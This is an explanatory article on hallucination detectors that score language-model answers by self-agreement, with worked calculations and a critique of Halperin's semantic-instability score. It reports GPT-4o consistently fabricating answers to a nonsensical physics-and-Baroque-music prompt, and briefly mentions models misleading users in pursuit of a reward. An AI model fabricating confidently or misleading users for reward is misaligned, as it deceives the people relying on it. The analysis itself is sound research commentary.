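# Low Semantic Instability and Confident Hallucination: What Consistency-Based Detectors Can and Cannot Show

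## How do detectors use a model's agreement with itself?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. The result usually reads fluently, whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination if it is false or unsupported by the facts or the material supplied, and they have built many tools that try to flag such answers before a user relies on them. Some tools check the answer against a reference source, and some examine the model's internal workings. Many others put the same question to the model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

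A consistency-based detector scores an answer by how far repeated or reworded runs of the same question agree, without checking the answer against the facts. It therefore works on questions without an answer key, and many versions work on commercial models that return only text. However, a model that gives the same false answer every time scores as well as one that is right every time. For example, in a 2025 experiment by the researcher Halperin, a deliberately nonsensical prompt had the lowest "semantic instability" score of all the prompts tested.

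### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

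Models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put each of 500 legal questions to three models 20 times, with identical text and the temperature at 0, and asked which party should win. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cause is uncertain because the models are proprietary, but possible causes include rounding differences when a processor adds numbers in a different order, and servers with slightly different hardware. The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split two to one, and answers to easier questions would probably vary less.

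Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also distinguish stability, which is how tightly a model's answers cluster across many runs, from confidence, which is how certain the model is that a single answer is correct. Researchers use "confident hallucination" loosely for both stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all runs, and high-probability errors, where the model assigns probabilities near 1 to the tokens of a wrong answer. The two often coincide, but researchers measure them differently, and consistency-based detectors measure stability.

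### Hallucination and confabulation

An answer can be factually wrong or inconsistent with the prompt. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) calls these factual and faithfulness hallucinations. If a user asks for a summary of an article that misdates a battle, a summary that repeats the wrong date is false but faithful to the article. Correcting the date without comment would make the summary true but unfaithful. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms, "intrinsic" for text that contradicts the input and "extrinsic" for text that is factually wrong and has no basis in the training data. Most of the experiments below concern factual errors, and the researchers check each answer against a reference answer.

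The best-known detector, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), targets only confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. In the paper's example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical. If the answer was picked by chance, resampling will often produce a different one, which can expose the error.

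### Semantic entropy, step by step

The software samples several answers to one question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1. The software then groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread across them.

Unlike older entropy measures, the method groups answers by meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, but an entropy computed over strings would count them as three different answers. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, which means that, given the question, if either is true, the other must be too. A language model is used to test for entailment, and Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its results agreed well with those of human raters. The software takes each answer in turn, compares it with one member of each existing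 group, and starts a new group if none match.

Each group then needs a probability. Where the model exposes its token probabilities, the software derives a probability for each answer, adds these up within each group, and rescales so that the groups sum to one. (It averages the log-probabilities over the length of the answer, because a long answer would otherwise look improbable merely for being long.) Where the model returns only text, a group's probability is its share of the samples. This "discrete" version performed about as well in the *Nature* experiments. In both versions the semantic entropy is

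H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take the sotorasib question and suppose, with invented counts, that ten runs give seven answers meaning G12C, two meaning G12D and one naming a different protein altogether. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

The scale for ten answers runs from 0, when they all share a meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two do. Detectors also use cruder summaries of the same ten answers. One is the majority share, here 0.7. Another is the share of pairs that agree, here 22 of 45, with 21 pairs inside the group of seven and one inside the group of two.

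Now suppose that all ten runs return G12D, the wrong answer. The runs form a single group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. The majority share is 1 and all 45 pairs agree. Ten runs that all return the correct answer, G12C, give the same numbers, because no term in the calculation depends on what the drug targets.

Mistakes in the grouping directly affect the score. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues' own data, a Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1998 in some runs and 1 October 1998 in others. The year does not entail the exact date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the detector flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

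*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller example. Of six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun, three give Earth, two Saturn and one Mars. Grouping the answers by mutual entailment produces five groups. For instance, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the reverse fails because the shorter answer does not mention Earth. Under the discrete formula, entropy rises from 1.01 nats with three groups, one for each claim, to 1.56 with five, although the model's claims have not changed.

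### Other measures of agreement

Semantic entropy varies only the random sampling and compares whole answers with each other. The main related methods differ in what they vary, what they compare, or both.

One of these relatives, SelfCheckGPT, needs only the text of the answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generate one main answer at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1, then compare each sentence of the main answer with each sample. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

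- a similarity score between sentences;
- multiple-choice questions built from the main answer, which a separate system answers from the samples;
- word-sequence statistics;
- a classifier that estimates whether a sample contradicts the sentence;
- a plain request to a language model to say whether the sample supports the sentence.

In the last version, a "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and a sentence's score is the average over the samples. With the ten sotorasib samples, a main answer of G12C would score 0.3, because three samples fail to support it. A main answer naming the stray protein would score 0.9. SelfCheckGPT's score applies to a particular answer, while semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to the question as a whole. This makes SelfCheckGPT suitable for long texts in which some sentences are accurate and others are not. It was tested on 238 biographical passages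 written by GPT-3, and human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

Manakul and colleagues explicitly assume that a model's samples will probably be consistent with each other if it has knowledge of a concept and diverge if it has hallucinated. A stable error, which recurs across samples, violates the assumption that hallucinated samples diverge.

Another family of detectors replaces the yes-or-no test of entailment with a distance. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, propose averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. One minus this average is the mean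 pairwise cosine distance. As in semantic entropy, only the random draw varies between answers. Grewal et al. argue that mutual entailment is too strict, and they show pairs of answers with similarities of 0.893 and 0.927 that the entailment test counts as different.

If every pair inside a group had a similarity of 1, and every pair across groups a similarity of 0, the 7-2-1 example would have a mean distance of 23/45, or 0.51. Real embeddings don't separate groups this cleanly. Sentences naming G12C and G12D differ by one letter and may lie very close together, although only one of them is true. A distance measure can therefore understate a disagreement that the entailment test would detect. The entailment test can also be wrong, by finding a disagreement where there is none.

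Embeddings can also be used to measure the spread of all the answers together. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes the volume of the geometric figure that the answers' embeddings span, which is small when the answers are similar. The paper explicitly excludes cases in which a model hallucinates with high confidence.

Another variant rewords the question, because an answer that is stable under one phrasing might change under others. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate three paraphrases of each question, sample eight answers to each paraphrase, pool all 24, and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy therefore reflects variation from both the wording and the random sampling.

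Paraphrasing alone changed little. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the detection score (an AUROC, explained below) rose from 0.828 to 0.840 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.817 to 0.829 for Qwen3-14B. On SQuAD without its source passages, it fell for both models. Gains were larger when Tong and colleagues also improved the grouping by combining exact matches, embeddings and entailment. With the better grouping, Llama 3 scored 0.870 on TriviaQA without paraphrases and 0.871 with them, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.833 to 0.887. The evidence that paraphrasing helps is therefore mixed, and on these figures a developer would do well to improve the grouping first.

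### Measuring the detectors

Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be calculated without choosing how high a score must be to trigger a warning.

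Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers held with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. One can treat the majority share in the sotorasib example as a confidence of 0.7 and check it this way. Halving every confidence value would not change the AUROC, because the order stays the same, but it would ruin the calibration. The best method can also differ between the two measures. Of the six methods Cherif compared, asking the model to evaluate its own answer had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, while semantic entropy had the best calibration once Cherif had corrected the direction of its scores.

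Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. They drew 400 test questions from each set and withheld the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. To decide whether a model was right, they took one more answer at a temperature of 0.1 and compared it with the reference answer. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings of tokens, 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

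These were strong results for 2024, but Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations. They exclude consistent errors that come from training on bad data, such as common misconceptions, as well as systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. They regard these as separate mechanisms that have similar symptoms but need separate treatment. Their marking still counted every wrong answer, including stable errors, so they describe the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. For a user who wants to catch wrong answers of any kind, 0.790 is the score rather than a lower bound.

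They also infer that confabulations made up a major share of the errors, because the trained classifier did worse even though it could in principle spot other kinds of error. This inference is indirect, since a simple classifier with 400 training examples per question set could do worse for other reasons.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under a common protocol, with five samples per question at temperature 1. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 across four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and the contradiction-based version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, scored higher than both on all four models, from 0.67 to 0.76, and needs only one answer per question.

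An AUROC for semantic entropy means little without the model, the questions and the number of samples, so the low figures do not show that the method stopped working after 2024. *OpenHalDet* used half as many samples, and its question-answering average includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a source passage. The passage appears to matter a good deal. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B scored 0.669 on SQuAD without the passages and 0.533, barely above guessing, with them. Cherif found that semantic entropy could do even worse on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, where it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones, although a simpler agreement measure reached 0.638.

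### The four cases

A model's answer can be stable or unstable, and correct or incorrect, which gives four cases. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for all four. In its experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 130 prompts five times at temperature 0.7. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, and instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. The majority answer counted as the model's answer, and a result was stable if all five runs agreed.

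| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** (421 results) | 381: correctly passed | **40: missed by the detector** |
| **Unstable** (99 results) | 38: false alarm | 61: correctly flagged |

Disagreement was a good warning sign here, as 61.6% of the unstable results were wrong, against 9.5% of the stable ones. But 40 of the 101 errors were stable, and Arana and colleagues write that their signal cannot detect these "by design". A detector can miss such errors and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC gives half credit when a wrong answer and a right answer get the same score. On these counts, the simple rule "treat any disagreement as suspect" has an AUROC of about 0.76. Reading unanimity as 100% confidence would also be miscalibrated, since 90.5% of the unanimous answers were correct.

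These proportions come from one mix of tasks and models, and other tests could give quite different ones. Whether an error counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. A model that gives a particular wrong answer nine times in ten will give it on all five runs in about 59% of tests, so some of the 40 errors might have varied over twenty or fifty runs. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every run, extra samples only make that answer look more reliable.

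## What is the semantic-instability score, and what did it show on a nonsensical prompt?

Halperin (2025) developed the semantic-instability score, S_H, to reduce false alarms. A good answer to a broad question has many parts, and different runs may pick different parts, which raises semantic entropy even though nothing is wrong. In *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, Halperin argues that a detector should therefore take account of what the prompt contained. S_H is the main score in his method, Semantic Divergence Metrics, which compares the content of the answers with the content of the prompt across several wordings of the same request.

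The method targets faithfulness hallucinations, in which an answer departs from the input, rather than factual errors. Halperin assumes that the prompt and any accompanying documents define the topics a faithful answer should cover. He also broadens "confabulation" to mean an answer that is incorrect and arbitrary relative to that input.

### From a prompt to a set of topics

The procedure has five steps:

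1. The software produces several paraphrases of the prompt. Halperin used ten.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase several times, with random sampling. Halperin took four answers per paraphrase, so each original prompt led to 40 answers.
3. The software splits all the prompts and answers into sentences and computes an embedding for each sentence.
4. It pools the sentences from both sides and sorts them into clusters of similar embeddings. Each cluster counts as a topic.
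5. It works out what share of the prompt sentences and what share of the answer sentences fall under each topic, and compares the two sets of shares.

To choose the number of topics, the software tries different numbers of clusters and finds the "elbow", the point after which more clusters improve the fit only slightly. It then puts every sentence in its own cluster and merges similar clusters until it reaches that number.

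Pooling gives prompts and answers the same list of topics, so a prompt sentence that mentions a telescope's launch and an answer sentence that describes it should land in the same cluster. These clusters are much coarser than the groups in semantic entropy, which separate answers that do not entail each other. For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" would very probably share a topic, though neither entails the other.

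### The formula for S_H

The score combines two distances between prompts and answers and divides the result by a measure of the prompt's breadth:

S_H = (0.7 × D_JS + 0.3 × W) / H(P).

D_JS is the ensemble Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the answers' mix of topics differs from the prompt's. The software averages the two mixes, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. On Halperin's scale, 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no topic in common. If a prompt divides evenly between topics 1 and 2, and its answers between topics 1 and 3, they share half their content and the divergence is 0.5. "Ensemble" means the software calculates a divergence for each paraphrase and its own answers, then averages the results.

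W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It compares the sentence embeddings directly, without using the topics. The prompt sentences form one cloud of points and the answer sentences another, and W is the smallest average distance the points in the first cloud would have to move to turn it into the second. W can therefore capture a shift in content within a topic.

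H(P) is the entropy of the prompt's topics, in bits. Halperin divides by it so that prompts of different complexity are easier to compare. As a result, a wide-ranging prompt gets a lower score than a narrow one with the same two distances.

For the nonsensical prompt, the published values give

S_H = (0.7 × 0.0942 + 0.3 × 0.7276) / 2.5850 = 0.2842 / 2.5850 ≈ 0.110.

Its prompt entropy of 2.585 bits was the highest of the seven prompts tested, and equals that of an even spread over six topics.

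Halperin chose the weights so that the topic divergence would supply about 60% of the score on average and the Wasserstein distance about 40%. He reports that nearly the same weights suited both experiments. However, his published values imply that the divergence supplied, on average, about 59% of the score in the first experiment and 33% in the second. The score therefore mostly reflected the Wasserstein distance in the second experiment, which included the nonsensical prompt.

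Halperin treats S_H as the "variance" of a model's behaviour, although it does not directly compare one answer with another. He calculates it over all the sentences from all the runs and expects it to depend on how widely they scatter.

### Semantic exploration

A second score measures how much an answer adds to the prompt, which Halperin calls semantic exploration and likens to "bias". It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prompt's topics to the answer's:

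KL(Answer || Prompt) = Σ a log₂(a / p),

where a is a topic's share of the answer sentences, p is its share of the prompt sentences, and the sum runs over all the topics. The result is the number of extra bits per sentence needed to record the answer's topics with a code designed for the prompt's. Halperin averages it over the paraphrases and, as with S_H, divides by the prompt entropy.

Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this measure is not symmetric, and it rises steeply when a topic takes up much of the answer but little of the prompt. A topic that fills half the answer but only 1% of the prompt adds 0.5 × log₂ 50, or about 2.8 bits. A topic that appears in the answer but not in the prompt would make the sum infinite unless the software replaced the zero with a small number. This probably explains why some of the values below are so large.

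Halperin also reports a normalized conditional entropy, Φ. This is the variety of answer topics that remains once the prompt topics are known, divided by the prompt entropy. He treats a value near 1 as appropriate and a value well above 1 as a warning.

### A test on three ordinary prompts

Halperin ran two experiments, both on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, which he calls set A, he wrote three prompts that left the model increasing freedom:

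- a summary of the Hubble Space Telescope in about 150 words, ending with its launch year and mirror diameter in a machine-readable format;
- a summary of *Hamlet* in three short paragraphs, on revenge, madness and political corruption;
- an account of the ethical dilemmas in an invented future, where an artificial intelligence has solved climate change but divided society by "cognitive purity".

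He predicted that S_H would rise in that order, and it did. The table gives the results for this experiment and the second one, set B.

| Prompt | D_JS | W | H(P) | S_H | Exploration | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Hubble | 0.4492 | 0.8162 | 1.9165 | 0.2918 | 7.1488 | 2.2190 |
| A: *Hamlet* | 0.4854 | 0.8782 | 1.8295 | 0.3297 | 5.1408 | 0.8524 |
| A: invented dilemma | 0.6626 | 0.8503 | 1.2147 | 0.5919 | 19.5591 | 1.9491 |
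| B: Hubble | 0.2330 | 0.6668 | 1.8674 | 0.1945 | 1.7206 | 1.9428 |
| B: Keynes and Hayek | 0.1681 | 0.6708 | 2.2480 | 0.1419 | 0.8644 | 2.2956 |
| B: AI trends | 0.1203 | 0.7422 | 1.9183 | 0.1600 | 0.0334 | 2.2450 |
| B: physics and Baroque music | 0.0942 | 0.7276 | 2.5850 | **0.1100** | 0.0154 | **0.6253** |

Φ rose in the same order as S_H in set A, from 0.95 to 1.05 to 1.51. Exploration was by far the highest for the invented dilemma, where GPT-4o had to make up most of the content. It was higher for Hubble than for *Hamlet*, which Halperin suggests is because collecting scattered facts about a telescope took the model further from the prompt than following three set themes.

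Semantic entropy, his baseline, did not follow the order. It was highest for the factual Hubble prompt and lowest for *Hamlet*, and Halperin concludes that it can wrongly flag a varied but correct answer as doubtful. However, his version groups single sentences, while the one described in the previous section groups whole answers. If a summary makes eight different points in eight sentences, his version gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even if every run produces the same text. A high value may therefore reflect how many points the answers contain as well as how much they disagree.

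### The nonsensical prompt

For set B, Halperin wrote four prompts that called for responses of about 100 words. Three were ordinary requests: another summary of Hubble, a comparison of the economists John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek, and a review of trends in AI with a forecast of their effect on jobs. The fourth was a request to analyze how quantum chromodynamics influenced the harmony of 18th-century Baroque music.

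Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that binds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. Physicists developed it in the 1970s, so it cannot have influenced Bach. The prompt nevertheless assumed that it had. It told GPT-4o to discuss how ideas such as quark confinement "may have pre-figured" musical tension and resolution, and to describe a link between gluon fields and figured bass, the shorthand from which Baroque keyboard players worked out their chords. The answer had to end with a "fictional name" for the main researcher and a year between 1700 and 1780. Halperin called this prompt "Forced Hallucination" because he considered any coherent answer to it a hallucination by definition.

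The nonsensical prompt had the lowest S_H of all seven, at 0.1100. It was also lowest on exploration, at 0.0154, and on semantic entropy, at 0.6253 for the original wording. Averaged over the paraphrases, semantic entropy was 1.69 for this prompt and between 2.12 and 2.33 for the other three in set B. This prompt was therefore the most stable by both the baseline and the new score, though their rankings of the other prompts differed.

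Halperin calls this his most striking result. He interprets S_H as a measure of semantic instability, not factual correctness. GPT-4o responded to the nonsense with a stable "evasion strategy", a template it repeated with little change in topic or content, rather than with random or scattered text. He infers that a very low score on a prompt already known to be nonsensical can reveal a tendency to produce confident, consistent falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. This inference depends on knowing that the prompt is nonsensical, because the ordinary prompts in set B also had low scores, which Halperin reads as signs of stable and well-aligned answers.

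Halperin finds further support in a heatmap, a grid that shows how often each prompt topic occurs with each answer topic. For the nonsensical prompt, every row was the same, so the mix of answer topics did not depend on the prompt topic. He takes this as a sign that the model had stopped connecting its answer to the details of the request.

### The Semantic Box

Since a low S_H can accompany either a good answer or a fabricated one, Halperin combines it with exploration in a four-part chart that he calls the Semantic Box. Each part has an example from his experiments:

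| | Low instability | High instability |
|---|---|---|
| **High exploration** | Faithful interpretation (*Hamlet*) | Creative generation (invented dilemma) |
| **Low exploration** | Convergent response: a trivial answer or a confident hallucination (physics and Baroque music) | Faithful factual recall (Hubble, set B) |

Two of these placements contradict the usual logic of a consistency-based detector. Halperin puts truthful recall on the unstable side because, he argues, a model drawing on many real facts will include somewhat different ones each time. He marks the corner with the least instability and exploration in red, as the riskiest.

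That corner contains two different cases. If a user asks something simple, the model may give the same short answer every time because only one answer is possible. If the request is difficult or nonsensical, the model may repeat the same fabrication. The two scores cannot separate these cases, so Halperin suggests a second call to a language model to classify the prompt. An answer to a "complex" or "nonsensical" prompt would be flagged as a possible confident hallucination, while an answer to a "trivial" one would not. He reports no test of this filter.

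The chart also needs a boundary between low and high on each axis, but no single value of S_H produces the placements above, since *Hamlet* counts as low at 0.3297 and Hubble as high at 0.1945. Halperin accepts that one fixed threshold is not feasible, because the scores depend heavily on the kind of task. Even his two Hubble prompts, which called for similar summaries, scored 0.2918 and 0.1945.

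He therefore recommends that anyone using the method in a field such as medicine or finance first run it on representative prompts with labelled answers to learn what scores are normal in that field. He suggests that they could instead generate stricter and looser versions of each new prompt and compare its score with theirs, which would need fewer labels. He leaves both the large labelled test and this self-calibration to future work.

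### Halperin's later papers

In a follow-up paper later in 2025, Halperin changed the clustering step and scored the same seven prompts again. The new method, which Halperin (2025), in *Topic Identification in LLM Input-Output Pairs through the Lens of Information Bottleneck*, calls UDIB, assigns each sentence to the cluster whose members lie closest to it on average, with a penalty for joining a small cluster. The Wasserstein distances are identical in the two papers, so he evidently reused the same answers. In set A the scores became 0.3105, 0.3483 and 0.4489, in the same order as before. Set B changed more:

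| Prompt in set B | S_H, original | S_H, UDIB | Exploration, original | Exploration, UDIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 0.1945 | **0.1628** | 1.7206 | 2.1961 |
| Keynes and Hayek | 0.1419 | 0.2315 | 0.8644 | 2.8517 |
| AI trends | 0.1600 | 0.2924 | 0.0334 | 4.3878 |
| Physics and Baroque music | **0.1100** | 0.1832 | **0.0154** | **1.6880** |

The nonsensical prompt no longer had the lowest S_H, because the Hubble prompt moved from the highest score to the lowest. The other three prompts kept their order. Halperin thinks his conclusion holds, because the nonsensical prompt still scored closer to factual recall than to the more demanding tasks. He also prefers the new results for the ordinary prompts, since their scores now rise from recall to comparison to forecasting, as he would expect.

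The order at the bottom of the ranking changed because the score is divided by prompt entropy. Before that division, the nonsensical prompt still has the smallest weighted distance, at 0.412 against 0.438 for Hubble. But the new clusters raised Hubble's prompt entropy from 1.87 to 2.69 bits and lowered that of the nonsensical prompt from 2.59 to 2.25, which reversed their order. With both methods, GPT-4o's answers to the nonsensical prompt stayed close to the prompt. Whether they had the lowest instability score depends on how the software groups text into topics, and so does the Semantic Box's rule that truthful recall is less stable than confident fabrication.

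Exploration changed even more for the AI-trends prompt, from the second-lowest value in the set to the highest. Halperin attributed the low value to a repetitive template in the first paper, but describes the same task as open-ended synthesis in the second. The heatmap for the nonsensical prompt also changed, from identical rows to one prompt topic tied to one answer topic, with almost nothing elsewhere. Halperin interprets both patterns as signs of a fabricated template, although the answers do not depend on the prompt topic in the first pattern and are tied to a single prompt topic in the second.

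The second paper also gives some reason to doubt the comparison with semantic entropy in set A. It reports the invented dilemma's average over paraphrases both as 1.3708, the original figure, and as 2.6946. With the higher figure, the three averages would be 1.59, 1.90 and 2.69, and semantic entropy would rise in the same order as S_H.

*Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures to Tame Your LLM Demons* (Halperin, December 2025) keeps the topic clustering but replaces S_H with two new scores. The first, faithfulness, compares the shift in emphasis from a source document's topics to the question's with the shift from the document's topics to the answer's. The software finds the most similar pair of shifts that fits the data and measures the divergence D that remains between them. The score is 1/(1 + D), so it equals 1 if the answer can shift the emphasis exactly as the question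 did. The second score, semantic entropy production, uses ideas from thermodynamics to estimate how irreversible the step from document to answer is. Halperin tested both on ten sets of question, document and answer drawn from the risk disclosures in an NVIDIA annual report. Five of the questions paraphrased a broad request about the company's risks and five concerned its competitors, so none was nonsensical.

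## Does a low score reveal a confident hallucination?

Halperin treats a very low S_H as a sign of confident falsehood only when the user already knows that the prompt is nonsensical. For the Baroque prompt, the user knows that any account of how quantum chromodynamics shaped Bach's harmony is false, but has to read an answer to find out whether the model gave such an account or rejected the premise. If the answer is a fabrication, a low score suggests that the other runs were similar, so the model probably fabricates answers to this prompt regularly.

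Interpreting the score requires subject knowledge that the score doesn't supply. The comparison of Keynes and Hayek scored 0.142 and the nonsensical prompt scored 0.110. The formula uses none of the physics, economics or history needed to tell which request made sense.

### Three models and one nonsensical prompt

Suppose three models each answer the Baroque prompt ten times. The first tells the same story every time, in which a court musician foresaw quark confinement and used it to explain why dissonant notes must resolve. The second replies every time that there was no such influence, because physicists developed the theory in the 1970s. The third invents a new story on each run, with a different theorist and mechanism.

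| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Majority share | Pairs that agree | Should a detector flag them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fabrication each time | 0 | 1 | 45 of 45 | Yes |
| The same rejection each time | 0 | 1 | 45 of 45 | No |
| A new fabrication each time | 2.30 nats | 0.1 | 0 of 45 | Yes |

Agreement measures flag only the changing stories. The repeated fabrication and the repeated rejection have identical scores, so no threshold can separate them. Even so, a detector tested on these three models would have an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks the changing stories as more suspect than the rejection and gets half credit for the tie.

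Rewording the prompt would not separate the two models' scores if each model kept its answer. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes a measure called *Semantic Stability* that removes random sampling. The model answers each paraphrase of a prompt with its most likely tokens, and the score is the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. Both steady models would score 1. The paper defines the measure as self-agreement and distinguishes it from agreement with the facts or with a source document.

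Knowing that a prompt is nonsensical does change the odds of a fabrication, but a low score may add little information beyond that. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results on BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's set of 100 nonsensical questions. GPT-4o, the model Halperin tested, clearly pushed back on 12% of them. If the Baroque prompt were typical of such questions, there would be an 88% chance that GPT-4o went along with it at least in part, before anyone calculated a score.

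Whether a low score raises or lowers that figure depends on how often each kind of answer is stable. By Bayes' rule,

P(fabrication | low score) = 0.88 f / (0.88 f + 0.12 r),

where f is the share of fabrications that score low and r is the share of rejections that do, with partial acceptance counted as fabrication. Suppose that f is 60% and r is 90%, because there are many ways to invent a link and few ways to deny one. A low score would then reduce the chance of a fabrication to 83%. With the two shares swapped, the chance would rise to 92%. Halperin's experiment cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because it had no group of answers labelled as rejections.

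### Answers that echo the prompt

S_H compares answers with prompts, so it does not behave exactly like the agreement measures in the table. It might miss even fabrications that change from one answer to the next. Ten different made-up explanations involving quarks, gluons, figured bass and Bach could all fall under the same few topics in similar proportions, and the coarse clusters would hide most of the differences between them.

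A response that corrects a false premise could score higher than one that fabricates an answer. Suppose the prompt and a fabricated answer are both divided evenly among the same six topics. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. Now suppose a model rejects the premise, spends half its sentences on the history of physics, a topic absent from the prompt, and divides the rest evenly among the original six. The divergence rises to 0.31. With the Wasserstein distance and prompt entropy that Halperin published for the Baroque prompt, the formula gives 0.084 for the fabrication and 0.169 for the correction.

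In this invented case, S_H separates the fabrication from the rejection only because the rejection contained new material. A rejection consisting of little more than "quantum chromodynamics did not influence the harmony of Baroque music" would be as close to the prompt as the fabrication is.

Work on embeddings gives further reason to expect this problem. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which invented rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, impose a flat 15% withdrawal tax and mandatory payouts at 65. Every term belongs to the vocabulary of a correct answer, so according to the paper, the false and correct answers should have similar embeddings. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a similar failure in tests of embedding-based detection. The scores completely separated faithful from hallucinated answers on one set of questions, but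 the false-positive rate was 100% on HaluEval, where the false answers are plausible and close in meaning to the truth.

Halperin's figures fit the idea that the answers echoed the prompt. Because the prompt sentences were divided evenly among six topics, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prompts' topics to the answers' topics equals log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, minus the entropy of the answers. Halperin reports a divergence of 0.0244 for the pooled sentences, so the answers had an entropy of about 2.56 bits and were also spread almost evenly over the same six topics. GPT-4o evidently covered the prompt's topics in nearly the same proportions as the prompt did, which a competent answer to a sensible and detailed request could also do.

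The heatmap's identical rows are weaker evidence of a fixed template than they look. They correspond to zero mutual information between prompt topics and answer topics, which means that knowing one gives no information about the other. Mutual information was 0.0000 bits for the nonsensical prompt, but also for the valid prompt on AI trends, and it was below 0.005 bits for all seven prompts. Halperin himself suggests that standard mutual-information measures may not suit this task.

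The way the software builds the heatmap may explain the identical rows. Halperin describes counting how often prompt topics and answer topics occur together within each paraphrase and its answers. If this means pairing every prompt sentence with every answer sentence, and each paraphrase has one sentence on each topic, the rows must be identical whatever the answers contain. The even spread over six topics suggests that the Baroque paraphrases came close to having one sentence on each.

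### What division by prompt entropy does to the ranking

The nonsensical prompt's lead over the other prompts in set B comes largely from the division in the last step of the formula. The table shows the two weighted distances separately from that division.

| Prompt in set B | 0.7 × D_JS | 0.3 × W | Total | H(P) | S_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.363 | 1.867 | 0.1945 |
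| Keynes and Hayek | 0.118 | 0.201 | 0.319 | 2.248 | 0.1419 |
| AI trends | 0.084 | 0.223 | 0.307 | 1.918 | 0.1600 |
| Physics and Baroque music | 0.066 | 0.218 | 0.284 | 2.585 | 0.1100 |

The nonsensical prompt's total is 7% below the next lowest before division, and its score is 22% below the next lowest afterwards. Even if all four totals had been equal, its larger divisor would have put its score 13% below that of the Keynes and Hayek comparison.

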